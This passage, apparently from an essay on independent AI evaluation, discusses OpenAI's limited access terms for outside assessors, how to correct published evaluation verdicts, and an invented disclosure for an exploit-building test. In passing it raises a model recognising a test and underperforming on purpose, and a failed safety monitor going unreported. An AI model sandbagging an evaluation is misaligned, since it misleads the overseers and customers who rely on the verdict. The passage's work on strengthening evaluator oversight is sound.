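Most critics have focused on what Apollo and the other three assessors can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to. Each assessor has different terms. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its main factual points come from the published terms.

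Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem.

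Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks embedded auditing can work only with employee-level access. He called Sam Altman's promise of such access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly. Korbak was one of three safety staff OpenAI had fired, so he isn't neutral, but he knows how such an investigation works in practice.

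OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. UA.News adds that Apollo can suggest people to interview and that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it might be unfavourable.

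The critics are right that this is much less than employee-level access. Good disclosure terms can't make up the difference, because Apollo can report only the gaps it knows about. If staff discussed a failed monitor on Slack and nobody on the approved list mentioned it, Apollo wouldn't know to request an attestation, so it would have no refusal to report. Its reports should name the sources it couldn't search as well as the requests that OpenAI turned down.

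The agreement with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, shows why readers also need to know about financial ties. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is correct, Goodfire should mention the offer in anything it publishes about OpenAI's models, even though turning it down may be a sign of independence.

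### Correcting a published verdict

Evaluators will find some flaws only after they publish. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that METR had fixed a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The fix lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. METR also fitted alternative statistical models where it could, to show how much the results depended on other assumptions.

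A 20% cut would reduce a 10-hour horizon to 8 hours. A claim that the model can complete tasks of at least 9 hours would then fail, while a claim that its horizon is below 12 hours would hold by a wider margin. The correction also made progress look slightly slower, because the newest models' horizons fell most. At one doubling every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress.

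A correction should appear at the top of the original report and state its date, what was wrong, who found the mistake, the old and new results, and whether the verdict changes. The old version should stay available because people may have acted on it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a dated list of changes, so readers can check whether a figure they quoted is still current. People who relied on the verdict also need to be told directly, since few reread a report after making a decision.

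The evaluator should reopen the verdict if any plausible way of correcting the result would change it, or if nobody can calculate the corrected result. Anthropic's tiny BrowseComp correction would require reopening only if the pass criterion lay between the old and new scores. A corrected spelling mistake needs only a line in the list of changes. The same rule should apply to a fail, since a developer whose model failed because of a broken grader deserves a new verdict.

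Small corrections made after publication can add up, just as flaws found before it can. Suppose the model in the 200-attempt test passed with 24 successes, and reviewers later find three separate grader errors, each of which hid 3 working exploits.

| Total successes | 95% upper limit | Verdict with a 20% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | about 16% | Pass |
| 27 | 18.0% | Pass |
| 30 | 19.6% | Pass |
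| 33 | 21.3% | No longer a pass |

The evaluator has to recalculate the result with all the corrections made so far, or the pass will stand even when the evidence no longer supports it.

While the evaluator recalculates, the top of the report should say that the verdict is under review. The evaluator should also suspend a pass on a rule-out claim if the error could have hidden dangerous behaviour. Customers can then decide whether to keep using the system during the review.

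### A model disclosure

The invented disclosure below is for the version of the exploit test in which all 20 attempts on mobile phones were invalid.

> **The model receives a qualified pass, which excludes attacks on mobile phones.** It built working exploits in 24 of 180 valid attempts, using 10 million tokens per attempt. That is 13.3%, with a 95% upper limit of about 18%, and the ceiling is 20%. All 20 phone attempts were invalid because the simulated phone did not start, and the developer ended access before the evaluator could repeat them. Counting them as failures gives 12%, and counting them as successes gives 22%, which is above the ceiling. The evaluator could not assess whether the model recognised the test and underperformed. If it did, the score is too low. The developer paid a fixed fee and could redact confidential information but could not block publication. It removed one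 description of an exploit, which does not affect the verdict. This verdict was published on 4 December 2026 and has had no corrections.
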